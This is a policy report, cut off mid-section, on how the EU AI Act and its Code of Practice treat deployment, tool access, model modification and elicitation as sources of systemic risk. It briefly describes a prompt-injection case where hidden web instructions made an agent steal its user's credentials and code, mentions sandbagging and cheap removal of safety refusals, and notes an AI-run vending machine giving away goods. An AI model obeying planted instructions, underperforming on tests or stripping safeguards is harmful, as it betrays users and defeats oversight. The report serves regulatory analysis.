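# Deployment and distribution as sources of systemic risk in EU rules for general-purpose AI models

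## What EU law counts as a source of systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly risks of large-scale harm to people or society in the EU, and examine the sources of those risks.

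EU law counts a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and how people deploy and distribute it as possible sources of systemic risk. For example, a model that only answers questions in a chat window poses less of a cyber risk than the same model with permission to run code on a company's servers. The number of users and the form of release also matter. A developer can keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on its own machines, or publish them for anyone to download, run and change. The developer has to assess all of these conditions, although other companies and private users often decide them.

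### Models, systems and the companies around them

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission explains in its online FAQ on the Act that a model is an essential component of a system, but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. An AI agent is typically also a system, with at least one general-purpose model inside.

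*Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rougher test, in which the model can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

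Several kinds of actor handle a model on its way to the public:

- The **provider** develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Payment makes no difference, so a company that gives its weights away is a provider too.
- An **integrator** builds a model into an AI system. The Act's term is "downstream provider".
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. A bank whose staff work with an AI assistant is a deployer. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is not, and counts only as an end-user.
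- A **downstream modifier** changes another provider's model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Only in exceptional cases does such a company become the provider of a model in its own right, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

One company can hold several of these roles. In an invented example, a provider trains a model using 6×10^25 FLOP. It runs its own chat app, with 8 million monthly users in the EU. It also sells access to 12,000 EU business customers through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Three of those customers run apps with 5 million monthly users between them. The company is considering releasing the weights. It is the provider of the model and, for its own app, the integrator, because the Act's definition of a downstream provider covers companies that integrate their own models.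 The three app companies are integrators. If the company releases the weights, anyone who fine-tunes them will be a downstream modifier, and the provider may well not know who they are.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the systems that contain it to the people who use them.

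Because the middle part of the definition joins reach and foreseeable harm with "or", a model with few users can also carry systemic risk if the foreseeable harm is grave enough. The obvious example is help with a biological weapon, since only one group needs to use it. Wide reach is not enough by itself, because the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. A mediocre chatbot with an enormous audience could do a lot of damage that does not meet this condition.

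The definition does not make clear which models it covers, so the legislators added a numerical presumption. Under *Article 51* on the European Commission's site, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The fictional provider's model took six times that amount. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and describes it as under review. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The July 2026 amendments, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change these rules.

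Once a model falls into the class, its provider has four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. They appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, and in short they are:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources";
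- to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The duty to assess sources covers risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The word "use" is the firmest legal basis for including deployment, so a provider cannot limit its assessment to the model as it was before release.

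### Where deployment enters the law

The closest thing in the Act to a list of sources of systemic risk is *Recital 110* (available on the European Commission's site). Article 55 has no such list. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, which are.

Under recital 110, systemic risks *increase* with a model's capabilities and reach, but are merely *influenced by* a longer list of factors, including conditions of misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its level of autonomy, its access to tools, its release and distribution strategies, and the potential to remove its guardrails. Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures that keep a model from doing harm, such as trained refusals and output filters.

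Under the recital, more capability and more users therefore count as more risk, while tools and release could raise or lower it. A provider may argue that a certain form of release lowers a particular risk, perhaps because it helps defenders more than attackers, but it would need evidence. It could hardly make the same argument about ten million extra users, at least under the recital's wording.

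*Recital 114*, on the European Commission's site, states that the duties apply whether a provider supplies the model alone or embeds it in a system or product. It adds that the provider should cooperate with others along the value chain and keep assessing risk throughout the model's life.

Deployment can determine whether a model is classed as a systemic-risk model. In 2023 the Council of the EU circulated a compromise text with two numerical thresholds for the class, one for training compute and one for the number of business users. Only the compute threshold remains in Article 51. User numbers are now among the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission weighs when it considers designating a model.

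The annex, in a copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria. Points (a) to (d) concern the model's make-up: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, the computation used to train it, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images. Point (e) covers measured capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and the tools the model has access to. Point (f) is reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users.

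None of this changes the classification of the fictional provider's model, which already follows from its training compute. It could change the classification of a competitor's model trained with, say, 8×10^24 FLOP (also an invented figure) if the competitor has just as many business customers. Tools could also matter in such a case, since the European Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation.

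### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) gives the fullest account of what counts as a source of systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk.

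The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that signs the Code, called a Signatory, gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by other means. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, on the opening page of the Safety and Security Chapter, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

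The Code is also a stopgap, since Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised European standard is published. A provider that meets such a standard will be presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers, but following the Code creates no such presumption. The AI Office could in principle find that a company followed the Code in full and still breached the Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2026.

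In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as Signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. On 1 August 2025 the list had some 26 names, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had announced before then that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list. Neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers known for models with downloadable weights.

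The fictional provider has signed the Code, but a company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 if it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It must also assess sources of risk, and the Code's list is the obvious standard for checking whether it has missed any.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

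The chapter's glossary defines a *systemic risk source* as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. This is a low bar, because the factor need not cause harm by itself and nobody has to show that it probably will. Samwald and colleagues list 37 such factors in Appendix 1.3 and call the list non-exhaustive, so a provider that has considered all 37 may still have to look for others.

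The appendix has three parts. The 14 *capabilities* are things the model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping with weapons, persuading or deceiving people, and planning over long periods. The 10 *propensities* are ways it tends to behave, such as making things up, discriminating, and resisting changes to its goals. The remaining 13 items are headed "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". An affordance is something that a model's configuration or surroundings allow it to do. Most of these 13 items concern the deployment and the world around it, but a few, such as poor explainability, are properties of the model.

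The appendix lists the ability to use tools, including operating a computer through its ordinary interface, as a capability, and lists access to tools separately as an affordance. A model may have learned in training to write correct commands for a database, and it keeps that skill wherever it is deployed. It has access only once somebody connects it to a database and lets its commands run. The fictional provider can measure the skill once for each version of the model, but access may differ for each of its 12,000 business customers.

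Other sources form similar pairs, such as the capability to operate autonomously and the level of human oversight, or the capability to control physical systems and access to such systems. A tendency to collude with other AI models has no effect until a deployment brings the model into contact with them. A laboratory evaluation of the capability or propensity in each pair does not measure the conditions of deployment.

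A Signatory uses the list when it identifies the risks its model could pose and analyses their nature and sources to decide which are systemic. Every Signatory must treat four risks as systemic without this analysis: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The list of sources therefore mainly affects whether a provider considers other risks, such as a danger to public mental health from a chat app with millions of users.

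That leaves the provider with a lot of discretion. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that systemic risk in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models may do, and that the law delegates defining it to private companies. The objection has some force here, because two careful providers could consider the same 37 factors and identify different risks. But the list makes omissions visible. A provider that has never considered how many people use other companies' apps built on its model cannot easily claim that it did not know it was supposed to.

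### Who controls the thirteen deployment sources

Appendix 1.3.3 does not sort its 13 items by who controls them. For a model that its provider hosts and offers through an API, the usual position is this:

| Point | Source in plain words | Mainly up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to tools (including other AI systems), computing power or physical systems | Integrator or user |
| 2 | Scalability: how fast, in what volume and in how many parallel copies the model can work | Provider |
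| 3 | How the provider releases and distributes the model | Provider |
| 4 | How closely humans supervise what the model does | Integrator or user |
| 5 | How easily an attacker can remove the safeguards | Provider |
| 6 | How easily the model can leak or a thief can steal it | Provider |
| 7 | Poor security of the infrastructure | Provider |
| 8 | Number of business users and end-users, including end-users of other companies' systems that contain the model | Integrator or user |
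| 9 | Offence-defence balance, including how many malicious actors there are and how able and motivated they are | Nobody |
| 10 | Fragility of the social, ecological or other environment that the model may affect | Nobody |
| 11 | Poor explainability or transparency of the model | Provider |
| 12 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | Integrator or user |
| 13 | Use for purposes that do not suit the model | Integrator or user |

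Most of the provider's six sources of systemic risk are questions of engineering, money and business strategy. A provider can pay for better security or limit how many requests a customer sends per minute. Explainability fits this description less well because no developer can yet fully explain why a large model gives the answers it does. A provider can still publish documentation and study its model's inner workings.

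The sources that depend on integrators and users can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose one of the fictional provider's three big app customers connects the model to a payment service and lets it book trips without asking the traveller to confirm. The app company has changed the model's tool access and level of human oversight, and if the feature is popular, the number of end-users will also rise. The provider may see only extra traffic on its API. It has some influence because it writes the terms of use and chooses which functions the API supports. For its own app, it makes all these choices. Because point 8 covers the users of other companies' systems, the provider's assessment should include the 5 million people on the three apps along with its own 8 million.

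No one controls the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given ability helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both, and who benefits more depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are, and how quickly the owners of vulnerable software install repairs. A provider also can't control how fragile the environment is, since it can't modernise a hospital's computers, for example. It can only estimate these conditions, and to do so, Samwald and colleagues have Signatories gather "model-independent information" from research literature, incident databases, market analyses and forecasts.

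Release strategy differs from the other 12 because it can change who controls several of them. While the fictional provider hosts the model, it can slow down a customer's requests, withdraw a tool or close an account. If it publishes the weights, it can only predict much of what it used to control, because each person who downloads them decides how many copies to run, what to connect them to and whether anyone supervises the result. That person can also work on removing the safeguards in private.

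The chapter's recitals, like those of the Act, explain how to read the commitments that follow. One recital limits the assessment to what is reasonably foreseeable. Within that limit, the assessment should include the architecture of the surrounding system, the other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs. In another recital, Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with integrators and downstream modifiers, which may involve agreements to share information.

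Carey finds a gap in the Act's division between models and systems. The Act recognises systemic risk at the level of the model, but the harm happens in systems, which may escape meaningful oversight unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Appendix 1.3.3 closes part of that gap, because the model's provider now has to examine tool access, oversight and user numbers in the systems built on the model. However, the provider controls only about half of the sources. Article 55 does not oblige the travel app's owner to consider how the app's payment connection affects systemic risk, unless the owner has changed the model so much that it has become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

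## Working out who is the provider of a model

The provider of a model has the duty to assess systemic risk, so a company first has to establish whether it is the provider. The Act's definition leaves some cases open, such as when a company downloads a model, trains it further and sells the result under a new name. The main guide to these cases is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025).

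The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should expect to have to justify doing so. The Commission can amend or withdraw them as technology, the market and case law develop. Their official download page offers only the July 2025 text and lists no amendment.

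### Placing a model on the EU market

A company places a model on the EU market when it makes the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This applies wherever the company is based, but a company outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

According to the European Commission's examples, a company places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU through an API, a cloud service, a software library or a public repository, or when it copies the model onto a customer's own servers. Releasing a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store also counts, because the model inside reaches the market along with the product. Even a company that never gives anyone else access to its model places it on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others,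 or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to decide European customers' claims would seem to have placed that model on the market.

When a developer uploads its model to a repository, the provider is still the developer, not the repository's owner. If a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

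The fictional provider placed its model on the market when people in the EU could first use it, through the app or the API. Publishing the weights would not place it on the market again, and further training would not produce a new model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general capabilities from a large amount of data. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text is explicit on this point. The fictional provider could use another 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and still have the same model, but it would have to keep its risk assessment up to date throughout.

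### Models released outside the EU

When a developer supplies a model to an integrator in the EU, the developer is the provider of the model. The integrator is not normally the provider of the model, but it may be the provider of the AI system. The three app companies that use the fictional provider's model are integrators of this kind.

A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. Suppose the fictional provider had offered its model only in the United States, and a customer there built it into a translation service and began selling the service in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model would reach the EU market at the same moment as the service, and the fictional provider would be the model's provider even if it had no European customers of its own.

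A developer can avoid being treated as a model's provider by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including its integration into systems intended for that market. If an integrator nevertheless sells a system containing the model in the EU, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

The Commission does not prescribe a form for the exclusion. A licence clause that forbids distribution, use and integration for the EU market would probably be enough. A developer that only blocks European visitors from its website would have a weaker case, because the block does not affect products that its customers build and sell.

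An integrator that becomes the provider takes on demanding obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must document the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. An integrator that did not train the model may lack this information. If the model carries systemic risk, the integrator must also evaluate it and mitigate the risks. It may be unable to comply without the developer's help, so it should check the licence for an EU exclusion before building on the model.

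### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under a recital of the Act, modifying a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

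The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning a model with ten times as many parameters on the same documents takes roughly ten times as many operations. A fixed threshold would therefore be stricter for those who modify large models than for those who modify small ones.

Developers do not always disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The table compares each threshold with a fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP.

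| What the modifier knows | Threshold (FLOP) | Size relative to the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 6×10^25 FLOP, like the fictional model | 2×10^25 | 20,000 times |
| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | about 3.3×10^24 | about 3,300 times |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | about 3.3×10^22 | about 33 times |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) presents the two fallback figures as the ordinary thresholds. For a modifier that knows the fictional model's training compute, this would put the line six times too low.

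A modifier close to the one-third threshold has to calculate its compute carefully. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. The fictional provider's 6×10^25 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 4.2×10^25 to 7.8×10^25, and one third of it from 1.4×10^25 to 2.6×10^25. For models with systemic risk, the count should include compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards, but it need not include compute used for evaluations.

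The relative threshold has an odd effect when the original model is very large. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.5×10^25 FLOP is presumed to have a model with systemic risk, but one that uses the same amount to modify the fictional model falls below the threshold of 2×10^25 FLOP and, by the indicative criterion, is not a provider.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. Some of the fictional provider's business customers might fine-tune it by sending their own data through the API, while the provider's servers do the training and store the result. The Commission would decide such a case on its facts. Control over the weights may be an important factor, and it points towards the provider as the modifier. If the provider publishes the weights, people who fine-tune their own copies will clearly be the modifiers.

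### What the new provider has to do

A modifier that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than a company that trained a model from scratch. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content only have to cover the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU may also need an authorised representative.

This relief does not extend to systemic risk. If the original model is classified as having systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. A company that used 2.5×10^25 FLOP to modify the fictional model would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties in Article 55 for the modified model. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. The Commission does not explain how far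 the new provider may rely on the original provider's tests.

### Whether compute tracks risk

The European Commission defends the high threshold as a way to spare small developers. Most fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model, so the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

This argument is serious because there are so many modifiers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Even a short risk assessment for each would be a lot of work for the modifiers and the AI Office. Another advantage of compute is that a modifier can estimate it in advance.

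The criterion works tolerably well for documentation duties, since a modification that uses a lot of compute has usually used a lot of new data too, but it works badly for systemic risk. Williams and colleagues report that researchers have cheaply undone models' trained refusals while largely preserving their capabilities. Someone who did this to the fictional model with a fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP would have used one twenty-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues listed this problem as a disadvantage of compute criteria four months before the guidelines came out, and added that a modifier can stop just short of the threshold.

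Compute is also a poor guide to gains in capability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from techniques applied after training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. Yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If compute is proportional to cost, 1% for the fictional model is 6×10^23 FLOP, about 1/33 of the threshold. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts or software that turns a model into an agent, need no training and would not count towards the threshold.

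A modifier that uses no more than a third of the original model's compute has good reason to think that it is not a provider. In its FAQ, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than that. The guidelines also contain explicit exceptions, in both directions, to the numerical test for what counts as a general-purpose model, but none to the test for modifiers. The Commission could still reply that its criterion is only indicative and that the underlying principle explicitly mentions systemic risk, so someone who strips out a model's safeguards could be a provider whatever the compute.

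The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It wants to spare small developers, which is a good reason for a narrow rule, but a narrow rule need not use compute to decide whom it covers.

### Comparing behaviour instead

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned a study of one alternative. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing the original and modified models and measuring how far their behaviour differs. It belongs to a collection of six studies that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025).

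The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer starts from a capability profile, which gives a model a level in each of four cognitive domains. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels and C₁′ to C₄′ the modified model's. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the modified model 4, 4, 5 and 4.5 (invented figures), the distance is 1.5. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a set limit. The distance is the sum of the differences rather than the largest one because a sum adds up over successive changes in the same direction, so a chain of small modifications would show up in the total.

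Their other measure compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. This measure can detect narrow changes that don't affect the overall scores, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model. They set no limit for either measure and regard that as a decision for policymakers.

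Capability profiles can miss the same changes that compute misses. A fine-tune that removes refusals could leave all four capability levels unchanged, so the distance between the original and modified models would be close to zero. The paper acknowledges that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but it leaves a profile of propensities to future work. Comparing the models' answers might work better if the questions covered dangerous subjects, but the standard form of that method works only with multiple-choice questions, which are an awkward way to test whether a model will refuse a request in conversation.

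Behavioural tests also take more work than counting operations, and nobody can run them until the modification is finished. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider compute and other proxies, but want experiments done before a threshold is set. A regulator would modify a range of models using the same method at several strengths, measure how their profiles changed, and set a compute threshold only if compute predicted the change well enough.

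They give two reasons to doubt a simple relationship. Some fine-tuning methods achieve their effect with much less compute than others, and adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. The Commission cites no such experiments for its one-third figure, which it bases on the "expectation" that a modification of this size will change a model significantly.

### Rules aimed at modifiers

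Williams and colleagues start from the question of whom to regulate. They compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

A government could place duties directly on modifiers. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification, but it would have to supervise a large and varied group, many of whom know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed.

The EU could instead require the original developer to guard against modification, such as by vetting customers, monitoring what they fine-tune on, or blocking fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it could also push developers to forbid harmless changes, and many of the measures are impractical once the weights are public.

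The last approach is to rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. It needs the least new law, but courts generally step in after the harm, when it may be hard to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Small developers may also never read the guidance.

The authors recommend voluntary guidance and duties for original developers. They would add duties for some modifiers if modified models still caused enough harm. In their sketch, a modifier would come under the rules only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register with the authority and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

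Compute is only one possible warning sign in the sketch, with a suggested threshold that might start at 10% of the one that brings original models into the regime. For the EU's systemic-risk class, this would be 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold for the fictional model but still 1,000 times the compute of the fine-tune in the table. The condition about safeguards would catch that fine-tune instead.

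Williams and colleagues point out that aviation regulators already sort modifications by their effects. A change to an aircraft counts as minor if it does not appreciably affect properties such as weight, balance or structural strength, while an extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate.

A safeguards test would not apply to a small firm that adapts the fictional model to legal contracts, if the firm had no reason to suspect a serious risk. It would apply to a company that removed the model's refusals and sold the result as an uncensored version, which has no duties as a provider of the model under the one-third criterion. But the test would miss developers who weaken safeguards without knowing it, which can happen even when they fine-tune on harmless data, and criminals would not register. The test would mainly affect identifiable businesses, but this is still more than the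 one-third criterion achieves for modifications that use little compute.

For now, the original provider remains responsible for assessing the risk from such modifications. The European Commission gives those who make large modifications their own duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of changes on that scale. The original provider can reasonably foresee the effects of small, familiar changes. Before the fictional provider publishes its weights, it should therefore find out how someone could modify the model with 10^21 FLOP.

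## Assessing tool access and integration into other software

A company can change what a model can do without modifying its weights. It can let the model run programs or send emails, give it more computing power for each task, or let it work unsupervised for hours. None of this counts as training compute, so the original provider still has to assess the systemic risk.

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, which is software that reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it and returns the results as new text. A model working this way is called an AI agent. After each result, it writes its next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

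### How the same weights become a different risk

An agent's tools determine what it can affect. A search engine lets it read public pages, and access to a company's mail server also lets it email the company's customers. Computing power at the time of use, or *inference compute*, determines how long the agent can work on a task. Developers often measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An agent limited to a small number of tokens may stop after one failed approach, while the same agent with a much higher limit can try fifty.

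Autonomy affects whether a person can catch a mistake in time. A traveller who has to confirm each booking can reject a wrong one in a few seconds, but an agent that pays without asking will have spent the money before the traveller sees the mistake. Connections to other AI systems let agents divide up work, but also let one agent's errors spread to the next.

Tools can also let outsiders manipulate an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an attack that relied on the ability of Antigravity, a Google agent, to read web pages. The attackers hid instructions in a website, and the agent followed them and stole its user's login details and code.

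The same tools can give different results in different places. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices, and an improved version did fairly well. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it also gave away a PlayStation 5.

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues write that a single model can have many versions, including versions with access to different tools. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The fictional provider could not test only the version in its chat app and treat the result as valid for its API.

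### Listing the tools and building equivalents

The Code does not prescribe a procedure for assessing tool access. One workable procedure is to list the tools the provider supplies and those integrators can add, then test the model with equivalents of both.

Suppose the fictional provider's app lets the model search the web, read uploaded files and run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. For each tool, the provider should record what the model can read, what it can change, where it can send data and whether it needs the user's approval. The provider should also record the token limit for a task and anything that several copies of the model share, such as a folder or a password.

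The integrators' list is harder to draw up. Many APIs support *function calling*, in which a customer describes its own functions to the model, the model outputs a call to one of them, and the customer's software runs it. The provider may see a function called "update_record" without knowing whether the record is a shopping list or a patient file. With 12,000 business customers, the provider has too many functions to list individually, but it can list types of access, such as reading private data, sending messages, spending money, running code, controlling machinery and calling other AI models.

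The provider can find out which types occur by asking its largest customers, reading their public documentation and looking at products built on rival models. It should start with the three big apps but also look at smaller integrations, because a small firm that connects the model to a waterworks may matter more than a recipe app with a million users.

Samwald and colleagues allow for gaps in this knowledge. A Signatory must keep a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". In the Model Report, which tells the AI Office why the Signatory considers the risks acceptable, it must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about use and integration. If the fictional provider doesn't know what a fifth of its customers do with function calling, it must therefore say so in the report.

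An equivalent tool need not be the real one. The provider can build a mock payment service that accepts the same commands as a real one and moves no money. Under the Code, test results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which a Signatory can show by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The fictional provider might end up with these four setups, all invented:

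| Setup | Tools and budget | Human check | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Web search, file reading, sandboxed code | User reads each answer | The provider's own 8 million users |
| Travel agent | Mock booking, payment and email services | None before payment | The largest integrators |
| Coding agent | Command line, code repository, package installation | Review at the end | API customers and users of similar models |
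| Attacker's agent | Custom scaffold, security tools on a closed network, 100 million tokens per task, 50 parallel copies, safeguards off | None | A skilled misuser |

### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security Chapter sets the standard for *elicitation*, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do in such tests. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques so that the tests are unlikely to miss an ability the model has and the model is unlikely to deceive its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly (known as sandbagging). Samwald and colleagues mention changing the inference compute, rate limits, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning the model and improving its prompts.

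Whatever techniques it chooses, a Signatory must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its risk scenarios. If a scenario involves an organised criminal group, the testers have to get as much out of the model as such a group could, so having an employee type a few questions into a chat window would not be enough.

The Code gives no figures for these misusers, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A provider could use that profile for its cyber scenarios. At an invented price of €5 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs €500, and a thousand such runs would use only half of the attacker's budget. A provider that stopped at one million tokens per task would have trouble arguing that it had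 matched such a group's resources.

The tests must also match the expected context of use, for instance by using equivalent tools or scaffolding. A Signatory must consider integrations that are planned or under consideration for its model. It must also consider integrations already in use for similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A *similar model* is one that the Signatory assumes, based on the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

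Suppose companies commonly run a rival's model as a coding agent with access to their servers. None of the fictional provider's customers has announced such a product, but the provider's API supports function calling, so the provider cannot rule out this use and has to test for it. Terms of use that forbid coding agents would be a weak reason to skip the test unless the provider enforced them. Once the weights are public, the provider can rule out hardly any use.

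Signatories also have to gather information about the market, so a provider could not easily rely on the words "if such integrations are known to the Signatory" to claim ignorance of a well-known type of product.

The teams running these tests must have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Between full assessments, a Signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it can define by inference compute or affordances. A material change in tools may also require an update to the Model Report.

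### How much computing power and scaffolding change the results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of inference compute on cyberattacks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the researchers gave seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, two simulated targets. One was a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, the other an industrial control system that takes seven. They ran the models with different amounts of inference compute and found that performance rose log-linearly, with no plateau in sight. In a formula, this means roughly:

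score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

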